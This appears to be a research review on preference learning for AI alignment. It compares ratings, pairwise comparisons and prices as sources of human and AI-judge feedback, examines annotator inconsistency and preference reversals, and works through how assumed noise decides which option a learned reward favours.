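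Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared ratings with pairwise comparisons on 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. Thirteen online workers rated single answers from 1 to 7. Thirteen others saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The researchers pooled three people's judgements of each item and converted the ratings into rankings, counting equal ratings as a tie.

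The ratings and the direct comparisons gave different verdicts on 59.4% of the pairs. The figure was 58% for 42,000 pairs that GPT-3.5-Turbo, then a popular model, judged in both ways. Most of these disagreements involved a tie:

| Verdicts from ratings and comparisons | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one mode only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

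Different people gave the ratings and the comparisons, so they would have disagreed somewhat even if the response mode had no effect. Bansal and colleagues also checked how well one person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, ratings and comparisons agreed 63.1% of the time. Agreement was therefore about the same between the two modes as between people who all made comparisons. The mode may still have had some effect, because the ratings and the comparisons each pooled three people's judgements, which should have raised the agreement between them.

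In a further test, annotators saw two answers together but gave each its own score from 1 to 7. The rankings from these scores disagreed with those from the separate ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. Both tasks asked for a number, so the disagreement can't come from the difference between scoring and picking. Bansal and colleagues suggest that annotators attend to different qualities when they see two answers at once. Confirming this would require knowing how often the rankings from separate ratings change when people rate the same answers again.

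Whether people rated or compared answers also affected which reward model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, then used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. People judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When they compared answers directly, unselected Alpaca answers won 33.9% of the time, the ratings-trained model's picks 39.2% and the comparison-trained model's picks 45.1%. When people rated answers instead, the ratings-trained model came out slightly ahead, with a gain of 5 points against 4.3. That 0.7-point gap could easily be chance with 553 instructions, so the study is better evidence that rating can hide an advantage than that it reverses one.

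### How well ratings agree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers should ask whether annotators' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They looked for people who had rated two very similar items and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, a data set of ratings of chatbot answers, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 240 of 673 (36%) were.

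The second figure overstates the problem because it comes from seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues themselves judged one request more harmful than the other in four of them. In one of these four pairs, one request asked for a more graphic account of cruelty to a cat. Up to a hundred people rated each pair. For the three pairs the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of people's ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

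PRISM also contains 44 cases in which someone rated exactly the same answer to the same prompt more than once, at least 15 points apart. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference to report | 25 | A reply to "Hello", rated 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
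| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact: the task failed | 4 | An answer that only repeated the prompt, rated 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | An answer that agreed with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

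In the second example, a person might see the neutral answer as balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. But it's hard to think of any reason for rating the greeting 10 and later 100.

That reasoning is also the weak point of the classification. Ghafouri and colleagues assigned cases to the first category largely because they couldn't imagine a stable preference about such content. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges ended up there. They take this as support for their categories, but their method made it likely. Someone who moved the slider carelessly could have produced the same three ratings of the greeting. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify borderline cases differently, and that a non-attitude can look exactly like a very unstable constructed preference. The 44 cases also can't show how common each category is among ratings in general,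 because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

Consistent ratings may still not reflect genuine preferences, because people can construct the same answer every time, as they can with prices. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "reassuring" when the developer meant "informative" will also be consistent. Because the study compares ratings only with other ratings, it can't show whether ratings and comparisons reflect a common value.

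Ghafouri and colleagues also examined whether inconsistency affects the verdicts that developers might train on. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If inconsistency were only random scatter around a shared value, the two halves should have had similar averages.

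But strict raters may look consistent only because they use so little of the scale. Someone who rates nearly every request between 90 and 100 can't contradict themselves by 15 points on those requests. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators in this way produces a better reward learner.

### Whether a richer noise model would be enough

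One reply to these findings is that developers already have the tools they need, because a model of the feedback can include separate error rates for each annotator and each item, and can therefore fit any pattern of inconsistencies.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes this approach. The method estimates which answer in each pair is truly preferred, then uses those estimates to calculate how often each annotator gives each label when the first answer is better and when the second is. It repeats the two steps until the estimates settle. An annotator who is right 90% of the time when the first answer is better and 60% of the time when the second is gets a reliability score of 0.75.

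Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the four categories need different treatments, which a single noise model doesn't provide even with more parameters. A constructed preference contains some information about values as long as the wording stays the same, but a rating with no preference behind it contains none. They add that the inconsistency in PluriHarms tends towards milder verdicts, which standard noise models handle badly.

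The second point is less persuasive than the first. A model with separate error rates for each label can represent a person who calls harmful requests harmless more often than the reverse. But the method assumes that every pair has a true preference. If most annotators favour confident-sounding answers, its estimates of the true preferences will reflect that bias, and it will give low reliability scores to the few who don't share it. As with choices and prices, a good fit doesn't show that the latent value exists.

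### People who do both tasks

More recent studies have the same people judge items singly and side by side. In Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time, marked errors in two translations side by side, and simply said which of two was better. The same three people judged each translation in all three ways. The table shows their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

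| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors, one translation | 0.218 | 0.235 |
| Marking errors, two side by side | 0.251 | 0.359 |
| Picking the better translation | 0.238 | 0.240 |

Asking translators to pick the better of two translations barely improved on having them judge one at a time. The largest gain came when they did the same detailed work as before but could see both versions. They were also far more likely to mark an error consistently when it appeared in both translations (67.5% of the time, up from 26.8%, for Chinese to English). Much of the advantage of comparisons may therefore come from seeing the alternative rather than from avoiding numbers. The choice of task had little effect on which translation systems ranked highest.

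*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer advantage for comparisons. Fifteen experts rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition, and also compared them in pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons than from ratings (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons per quality but received only one rating from each expert, which would favour comparisons, but Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage remained when they equalised the number of judgements. They use comparisons to set the order of the paintings, and the ratings on which experts agreed most to set the scale. This gives a usable score, but the rule for settling conflicts between comparisons and ratings is the researchers' choice and doesn't show which was right.

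Agreement between experts is also little evidence that comparisons are stable over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of AI answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% where they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. If ties are ignored, people who have a firm preference and misreport it one time in five would be expected to give the same answer 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68).

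In Bansal and colleagues' 2023 study, ratings and comparisons disagreed 34% of the time when both produced a winner, about as often as these ten people disagreed with themselves. The tasks and the pooling of judgements differed, so the match is only rough. But researchers who find that ratings and comparisons conflict need to measure how consistent each method is when repeated before they attribute the conflict to the response mode.

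### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models as judges, which makes it easy to repeat a question thousands of times. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o's scores on a five-point scale conflicted with its own comparisons for 28.0% of pairs, including pairs that were tied under only one of the two methods. They attributed the conflicts to the coarse scale. When they used a 100-point scale and averaged the scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, the rate fell to 22.6% for GPT-4o and from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B, so coarseness explains some of the conflict, but less than half.

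A judge can give two answers the same rating even when it can tell them apart. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, it used only about 20 values, and 59.8% of pairs tied. When it compared the answers directly, 3.9% tied. In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5's scores tied but the reference ratings favoured one answer, and GPT-5 picked that answer in 78.5% of its direct comparisons. The same underlying valuation could produce both these scores and these comparisons, since a coarse scale loses distinctions without reversing any.

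Comparisons can also pick up distinctions that shouldn't count. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues rewrote the losing answer in each pair to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four AI judges switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when comparing, but in only 9% when scoring. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them the same score at least 85% of the time, but called a tie in at most 7% of comparisons. Scoring may be more robust partly because it is less sensitive, since a judge that gives most answers the same score is hard to mislead. Together with Landesberg's results, the experiment suggests that comparing makes AI judges more sensitive to both relevant and irrelevant differences.

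Forced comparisons may create preferences. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 24 language models, when allowed to answer "equal" or "depends" to questions about their own preferences, did so between 48% and 100% of the time, depending on the model.

Noise alone can't explain how some AI judges behave. If a judge has a stable preference and makes independent errors at a fixed rate, it should contradict itself at most half the time when shown the same pair in both orders. The two-error model of preference reversals has the same limit. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that one judge, a Gemma model, contradicted itself 78.8% of the time. A judge that ignored the content and picked whichever answer came first 88% of the time would contradict itself about that often.

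A model's judgments can be consistent without being sound. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, tested three models that return choices and scores directly. One of them, Perplexity Decider, changed its choice between humorous texts only 0.08% of the time when the researchers repeated a question, but changed 40.4% of its choices when they swapped labels saying which text most readers had preferred. Another, Clef Flash, agreed with people's preferences between summaries 23 points less often when the researchers asked for the worse summary instead of the better one.

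These failures may matter less than they seem to if they occur mainly between answers of similar quality. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons behind most of the measured inconsistency are often the least important for recovering an overall ranking. Bansal and colleagues found that pairs of answers with conflicting verdicts were closer in rating. But a reward learner that has to choose among several good answers depends on these close comparisons.

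Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a model's answers reflect a single value, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six AI models a description of a person's tastes and asked for the most that person would pay for a flight, flat or hotel room. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change to make it as good as another. If a model says the person would pay up to $500 for one flight and $420 for a second with the same listed price, it should also say that the second would have to be $80 cheaper to be as good as the first.

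Ford and colleagues searched for the set of values that best fitted each model's average answers to both kinds of question. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at any price, but otherwise lets each item have any value. Even the best-fitting values left large discrepancies, particularly between the two kinds of question. Repeating the questions would not remove these discrepancies, because the noise had already been averaged out.

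## What each explanation implies for learning one reward

Ford and colleagues found that no single set of values fitted AI models' answers to two kinds of question. Learning algorithms that combine several kinds of human feedback usually assume that a single reward function underlies every answer. When two kinds of feedback disagree, these algorithms can only treat the disagreement as noise, and the amount of noise they assume in each kind determines which one prevails.

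### One reward behind every kind of feedback

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) state the general form of this assumption in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice from a set of options, even when nobody lists the options. For example, switching a robot off is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on.

A reward function scores what the robot does, so the model also needs a rule that maps each of the person's options to a behaviour. Switching the robot off maps to stopping and staying put, and leaving it on maps to finishing the route. Punishing the robot maps to the route the person had expected, because people judge robots against what they expected them to do.

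The person picks option *c* with probability:

Pr(*c*) = exp[*βr*(*c*)] / Σ exp[*βr*(*c*′)]

Here *r*(*c*) is the reward of the behaviour that *c* translates into, and the sum covers all the options. *β* describes how reliably the person picks better options. When *β* is zero they pick at random, and as it grows they pick the best option more often. With two bets and a *β* of 1 per pound, someone who values the P-bet £1.39 more than the $-bet chooses the P-bet 80% of the time.

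To combine different kinds of feedback, the learner multiplies the probabilities of all the answers, with a separate *β* for each kind if necessary, and looks for rewards that make the product large. Multiplying is valid only if the answers are independent once the reward is known. A shared tendency to overprice $-bets raises many prices together, so the answers are not independent unless the model includes that tendency.

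Combining different kinds of feedback can help in learning a reward. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot arm that has to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and a table. A hand-written reward worked in two training environments but did not determine the right behaviour in two others. Adding one corrected movement and one comparison settled it. In a test on grid maps, demonstrations narrowed down the reward fastest at first, and comparisons then refined it.

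In both cases, the researchers chose a true reward and derived the feedback from it, so the tests assume the simplest form of the measurement view. Jeon and colleagues warn that if the model of the person is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward than a designer could have written by hand.

### Tests that start from a known reward

Simulated feedback lets researchers compare the reward a system learns with the true one. But if every simulated answer comes from one reward, the test can't show what happens when people favor different options depending on whether they choose, rate or price them.

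*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and decisions to stop the system. In its model, a rater forms a noisy impression of the reward, and the rating depends on which cut-off points the impression falls between. The cut-offs can be unevenly spaced, but they are the same for every item, so better behaviour tends to get higher ratings. This is the increasing scale discussed earlier, which can't make median ratings contradict usual choices.

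Systems trained on one reward learned from all four kinds of feedback scored between 93.5 and 100 on six simulated tasks, where 0 means random behaviour and 100 matches a system trained on the true reward. Learning one reward jointly worked better than averaging separately learned rewards, which scored 54.9 on a task where the joint method scored 100.

Baur and colleagues also tested what happens when the learner's assumptions about people are wrong, for example when their comparisons are noisier than assumed. With faulty comparisons, ratings or stops, the combined learner kept at least 90% of its normal performance on two grid maps, but with faulty demonstrations it kept between 38% and 50%. These tests mostly varied the amount of noise, and none gave the simulated people a lasting bias towards some feature, such as a large prize or a confident tone. Baur and colleagues acknowledge that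 real feedback may be systematically biased and depend on context.

Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat a rating as a comparison with an imaginary item of neutral quality. Their method learns how good this neutral item is, which corrects for ratings that are too generous or harsh overall, but not for ratings that are too generous towards one kind of item. In their simulations, which also start from known scores, using both ratings and comparisons worked best when the order of the top items mattered most and the learner saved its comparisons for those items.

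Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, likewise generate comparisons and demonstrations from a true reward. They prove that if their measure of error falls below log 2 (about 0.69), the learned reward agrees with every ranking in the feedback. If one answer ranks the P-bet higher and another ranks the $-bet higher, the error is at least 2 log 2, so this guarantee can't apply.

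Some methods treat feedback as strict limits on the reward. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses how a teacher who has a reward in mind can convey it this way. Demonstrations ruled out the most alternatives when the teacher gave five pieces of feedback, but comparisons ruled out the most when feedback was unlimited. Such methods would rule out too much if the feedback were contradictory, as when a person chooses the P-bet but puts a higher price on the $-bet. The choice excludes every reward that makes the $-bet better, and the prices exclude every reward that makes the P-bet better. Only rewards that make the two bets exactly equal would remain, although neither answer suggests that they are equal.

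*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions. It uses signals such as response times to estimate how strongly people prefer one item to another, but compares these signals only within a group, such as one annotator's answers, because some people are slower than others. With simulated response times, it matched the standard method using 61% to 83% of the data. Developers could treat response modes the same way, comparing ratings only with other ratings. That would prevent differences in scale from distorting the reward, but it would not resolve a conflict about which item is better.

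### How assumed noise picks the winner

Let *d* be the P-bet's value minus the $-bet's, in pounds. Suppose people choose the P-bet 80% of the time but price it £9.45 lower than the $-bet on average. The £9.45 comes from Loomes and Pogrebna's second experiment. The learner assumes that choices follow the formula above with a *β* of 1 per pound, and that differences in price follow a bell curve centred on *d* with a standard deviation of *s*.

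Choices alone imply that *d* is ln 4, or £1.39, and prices alone imply that it is −£9.45. With equal numbers of choices and price differences, the best-fitting *d* satisfies:

0.8 − 1/(1 + *e*^−*d*) = (*d* + 9.45)/*s*²

The left side is the pull of the choices and the right side is the pull of the prices. If *d* is zero, the left side is 0.3 and the right side is 9.45/*s*². The choices therefore pull harder, and the fitted *d* is positive, only if *s* is greater than about £5.61 (*s*² > 31.5).

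| Assumed spread of price differences (*s*) | Fitted *d* | Bet with the higher reward |
|---|---|---|
| £3 | −£2.78 | $-bet |
| £5 | −£0.27 | $-bet |
| £8 | +£0.59 | P-bet |
| £20 | +£1.23 | P-bet |

More data of the same kind doesn't help. With *s* at £5 and 100 answers of each kind, the standard error of *d* is about 19p. With 10,000 of each it is about 2p, but the estimate is still −£0.27. A second developer who assumed *s* was £8 would use the same answers and become equally certain that the P-bet is better.

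The noise settings in Baur and colleagues' method act as weights here, although they point out that nobody has to set weights for different kinds of feedback by hand. The noise settings in Jeon and colleagues' formula do the same. Suppose people price bets under the BDM mechanism with random offers up to £50, so that an error of £*e* costs them *e*²/100 pounds on average. If *β* is 1 for both pricing and choosing, the formula implies that *s* is about £10, ignoring the limits on prices, and the learned reward is higher for the P-bet. If *β* is 4 for pricing, *s* is about £5 and the learned reward is higher for the $-bet.

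The learner could instead estimate the noise from the data. Suppose that the price differences have a standard deviation of £5 around their average. If the learner estimates *s* but keeps *β* at 1 for choices, the best fit is a *d* of £0.95 and an *s* of £11.54. This fit agrees with the choices and treats the gap between the two modes as extra noise in the prices. If the learner can also estimate *β*, it sets *β* to zero, which makes the choices random, and takes its *d* of −£9.45 from the prices. Choices between other bets would normally limit how far *β* could fall, but the example shows that one setting, here whether *β* is fixed, can easily reverse the result.

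A good estimate of *d* also does not show that there is a true value to estimate. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyze the Bradley–Terry model, which is the formula above applied to comparisons. They prove that fitting the model finds the scores whose predictions come closest to the observed choices, whether or not those choices came from scores. Pairs that appear more often in the data get more weight.

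Suppose people choose the P-bet over the $-bet, the $-bet over a sure £9.50, and the £9.50 over the P-bet, each 80% of the time. The developer's selection of questions then determines how the model ranks the three options. If all three pairs are equally common, the model gives every option the same score. If the first pair is three times as common as each of the others, the P-bet comes first and the $-bet last. If the third pair is three times as common as each of the others, the £9.50 comes first and the P-bet last.

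### If the answers are biased readings

If people have stable values but some response modes bias their answers, the learner needs a term for that bias. In the example, it could model the difference in prices as *d* plus a bias *b*, and the best fit would be *d* = £1.39 and *b* = −£10.84. A bias in choices would fit just as well but leave *d* at −£9.45, so the learner needs other evidence or an assumption to determine which response mode is biased.

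Repeated questions can at least show that a bias is present. In the version where the learner estimated *s*, it predicted that price differences would vary by £11.54 around £0.95. If people answer the same questions several times and their price differences vary by only £5 around −£9.45, noise can't explain the discrepancy.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend building such checks into preference data. Developers would repeat some items in different sessions, reword others without changing their meaning, and randomise the presentation order. They would also ask several questions about the same quality and record who answered, to find out whether annotators interpret a word such as "helpful" differently. To measure the effect of response mode, some annotators would also need to judge the same items in more than one mode.

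Experimenters can use items of known value to measure the bias and find which mode has it. For example, the card proposed earlier looks like the $-bet but pays a fixed sum. If people price it £10 too high relative to a similar card based on the P-bet, the experimenter can add £10 to the P-bet's side of the comparison between the actual bets, which changes *d* from −£9.45 to £0.55.

Developers could measure annotators' bias toward longer answers by adding unnecessary sentences to correct solutions of math problems. If annotators rate the longer versions 0.6 points higher on average, the learner could subtract 0.6 points from the ratings of other padded answers. This works only if the bias is the same for answers whose quality nobody knows, such as advice about a family argument, where extra sentences may also be useful.

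*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests deriving biases from the limits on people's time and attention instead of listing them one by one. A pricer who starts from the top prize and stops adjusting when further thought isn't worth the effort would overprice $-bets most. This approach gives more weight to decisions people made carefully, and it restricts which biases a learner can attribute to them. But it assumes that people's mistakes come from using limited effort sensibly, which is itself a claim about how they pursue their goals.

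### If values are imprecise

On the imprecision view, a single learned value for *d* is more precise than the person's own knowledge of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention utilities that take a range of values as one way to represent options that a person can't rank.

In the example, a cautious learner might record that *d* lies between −£9.45 and £1.39. Since the range includes zero, it would not recommend either bet. If £10 were added to both of the P-bet's possible payoffs, the range would become £0.55 to £11.39 and the learner could recommend the P-bet. An AI system that makes no recommendation could show the user both options, explain the difference or ask a further question.

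Storing a range for the difference in value between two options is better than storing a separate range for each. If someone is sure which bet they prefer but unsure what either is worth, the separate ranges could overlap and hide that preference.

Bayesian learners, such as Baur and colleagues' method, estimate the uncertainty about each reward, but this can't replace such a range. It is uncertainty about an exact value and normally shrinks as data accumulate. If the person's own preference is vague, the range should stay wide however many answers the learner collects.

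The learner must also be able to abstain. If it had to pick a bet and wanted to limit its worst possible loss, it would pick the $-bet, because picking the P-bet could cost £9.45 and picking the $-bet only £1.39. The prices would determine its pick only because they produced the larger difference.

It is less clear where the range should come from. A gap between two response modes may reflect a bias in one of them rather than vagueness. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, the ranges people reported or revealed explained their reversals poorly. Annotators could mark pairs they can't rank, but a learner should check those marks against repeated choices before relying on them.

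### If the question shapes the preference

If people construct preferences in response to a question, the learner should estimate a separate reward for each response mode, such as one to predict comparisons and another to predict ratings, without treating either as a faulty version of the other.

Developers would still have to decide which one to use. They could match the mode to the situation in which people will use the system. Comparisons suit a tool that offers two drafts to pick from. Ratings may be better for an assistant that gives one answer, since its users judge that answer without seeing an alternative. Matching the mode in this way makes the learner better at predicting people's reactions, though not necessarily at helping them.

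A second option is to look for answers that are acceptable in every mode. Suppose a developer has measured three possible answers in two ways:

| Answer | Share of comparisons won against the current answer | Average rating out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 70% | 4.1 |
| Detailed | 58% | 5.3 |
| Cautious | 45% | 5.8 |

Comparisons favour the confident answer and ratings favour the cautious one. If the developer requires an answer to win at least half its comparisons and have an average rating of at least 5, only the detailed answer qualifies. This avoids converting comparisons and ratings into a common scale, but the result depends on the thresholds. Sometimes no option will qualify, for example when the only options are a P-bet and a $-bet, because each loses in one mode.

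The construction view also makes the wording of questions more important. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) reports attempts to change how people answer so that their answers fit the learner's assumptions. Participants compared pairs of short paths for a vehicle that lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its goal. Some learners are built on the assumption that people prefer the path that collects more points, and others on the assumption that people prefer the path with less regret, meaning the one whose moves come closer to the best possible decisions. A path that picks up a coin but leads away from the goal can earn more points and still have more regret.

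The researchers tried three methods:

| Method | People per group | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Showing each path's points or regret | 39–43 | Clear shift towards either standard |
| Teaching people to apply a standard | 10 | Clear shift towards either standard |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Small shift towards points, no clear shift towards regret |

For the third method, the neutral question asked which path people preferred, and the two alternatives asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making". In a version of the task involving chance, a question meant to encourage a third standard reliably moved people towards regret instead. Better agreement also didn't guarantee a better reward. After people had been trained to count points, the learner that assumed they were doing so performed worse than it did with answers from untrained people.

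Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that these methods change how people express a reward without changing the reward itself. That is plausible in their experiments, because they had taught participants how many points everything was worth. No such points exist for a fair answer about abortion or a kind reply to a grieving person. Teaching annotators a standard for these cases might help them express a view they already had, or it might give them a view they didn't have before. Once annotators have been trained to answer in line with a learning algorithm's assumptions, the fit between their answers and those assumptions is no longer evidence that the assumptions were right.

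Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting several sets of answers, each based on a different standard. People who judge outcomes will say that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while people who judge decisions may say that buying the ticket was a mistake. Labelling each answer with the question it addresses would let a learner use both judgements, which would seem to conflict if they were pooled as answers to one question.

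Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and treat every attempt to measure a preference as an intervention that helps form it. They argue that developers should govern how AI systems influence people's preferences over time, instead of treating current preferences as a fixed target. They say the resulting preferences should be, for example, coherent, well informed, free from manipulation and endorsed on reflection.

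This gives developers a reason to record the exact question behind each answer, test other wordings and let people outside the company help choose them. But the measurement problem remains, because finding out whether people endorse a preference on reflection requires asking them, and the way of asking may influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran describe alignment as a control problem, which also raises the question of who should have that control.

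Some variation between questions is still useful evidence. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that if an annotator prefers one answer to another in 75% of contexts, it can be reasonable to train on this as a weak preference, unless the variation follows superficial features such as the order of the answers.

### Whether preferences should be the target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to making preferences the target of alignment, even if a learner could measure them well. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another but not why, so it gives little guidance about new situations. They propose modelling decisions in three stages: people evaluate the options by separate standards, such as honesty and helpfulness, then weigh these evaluations against each other as far as they can, and then decide. A learner that modelled the stages separately could represent someone who is sure which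 answer is more honest and which is kinder, but unsure whether honesty or kindness matters more.

Preference reversals fit this model fairly well if the weak reading of construction is right, since people's basic values would then stay the same while the weighing changed. A single learned reward would show neither the stable values nor the change in weighing.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still consider learning rewards appropriate for narrow tasks, where people are willing to make the necessary trade-offs. For general-purpose assistants, they recommend that the people affected negotiate and agree on standards suited to the assistant's role. Those standards could rule out flattery even if users chose flattering answers in most comparisons.

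A developer would still need people to judge whether answers meet the standards, whether by choosing, rating or responding in some other way. Judgements of honesty could depend on the response mode just as preferences do. But a standard can provide a reason for trusting one of their responses over another. If annotators pick a confident answer in comparisons but give it a low rating because it contains an error, a standard of accuracy favours the rating.

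Standards are less decisive where people can reasonably disagree. A financial adviser's role doesn't determine whether a client should prefer a 0.8 chance of £12 or a 0.25 chance of £50. But it could require the adviser to explain both bets, point out that the client's price contradicts their choice, and leave the decision to the client.
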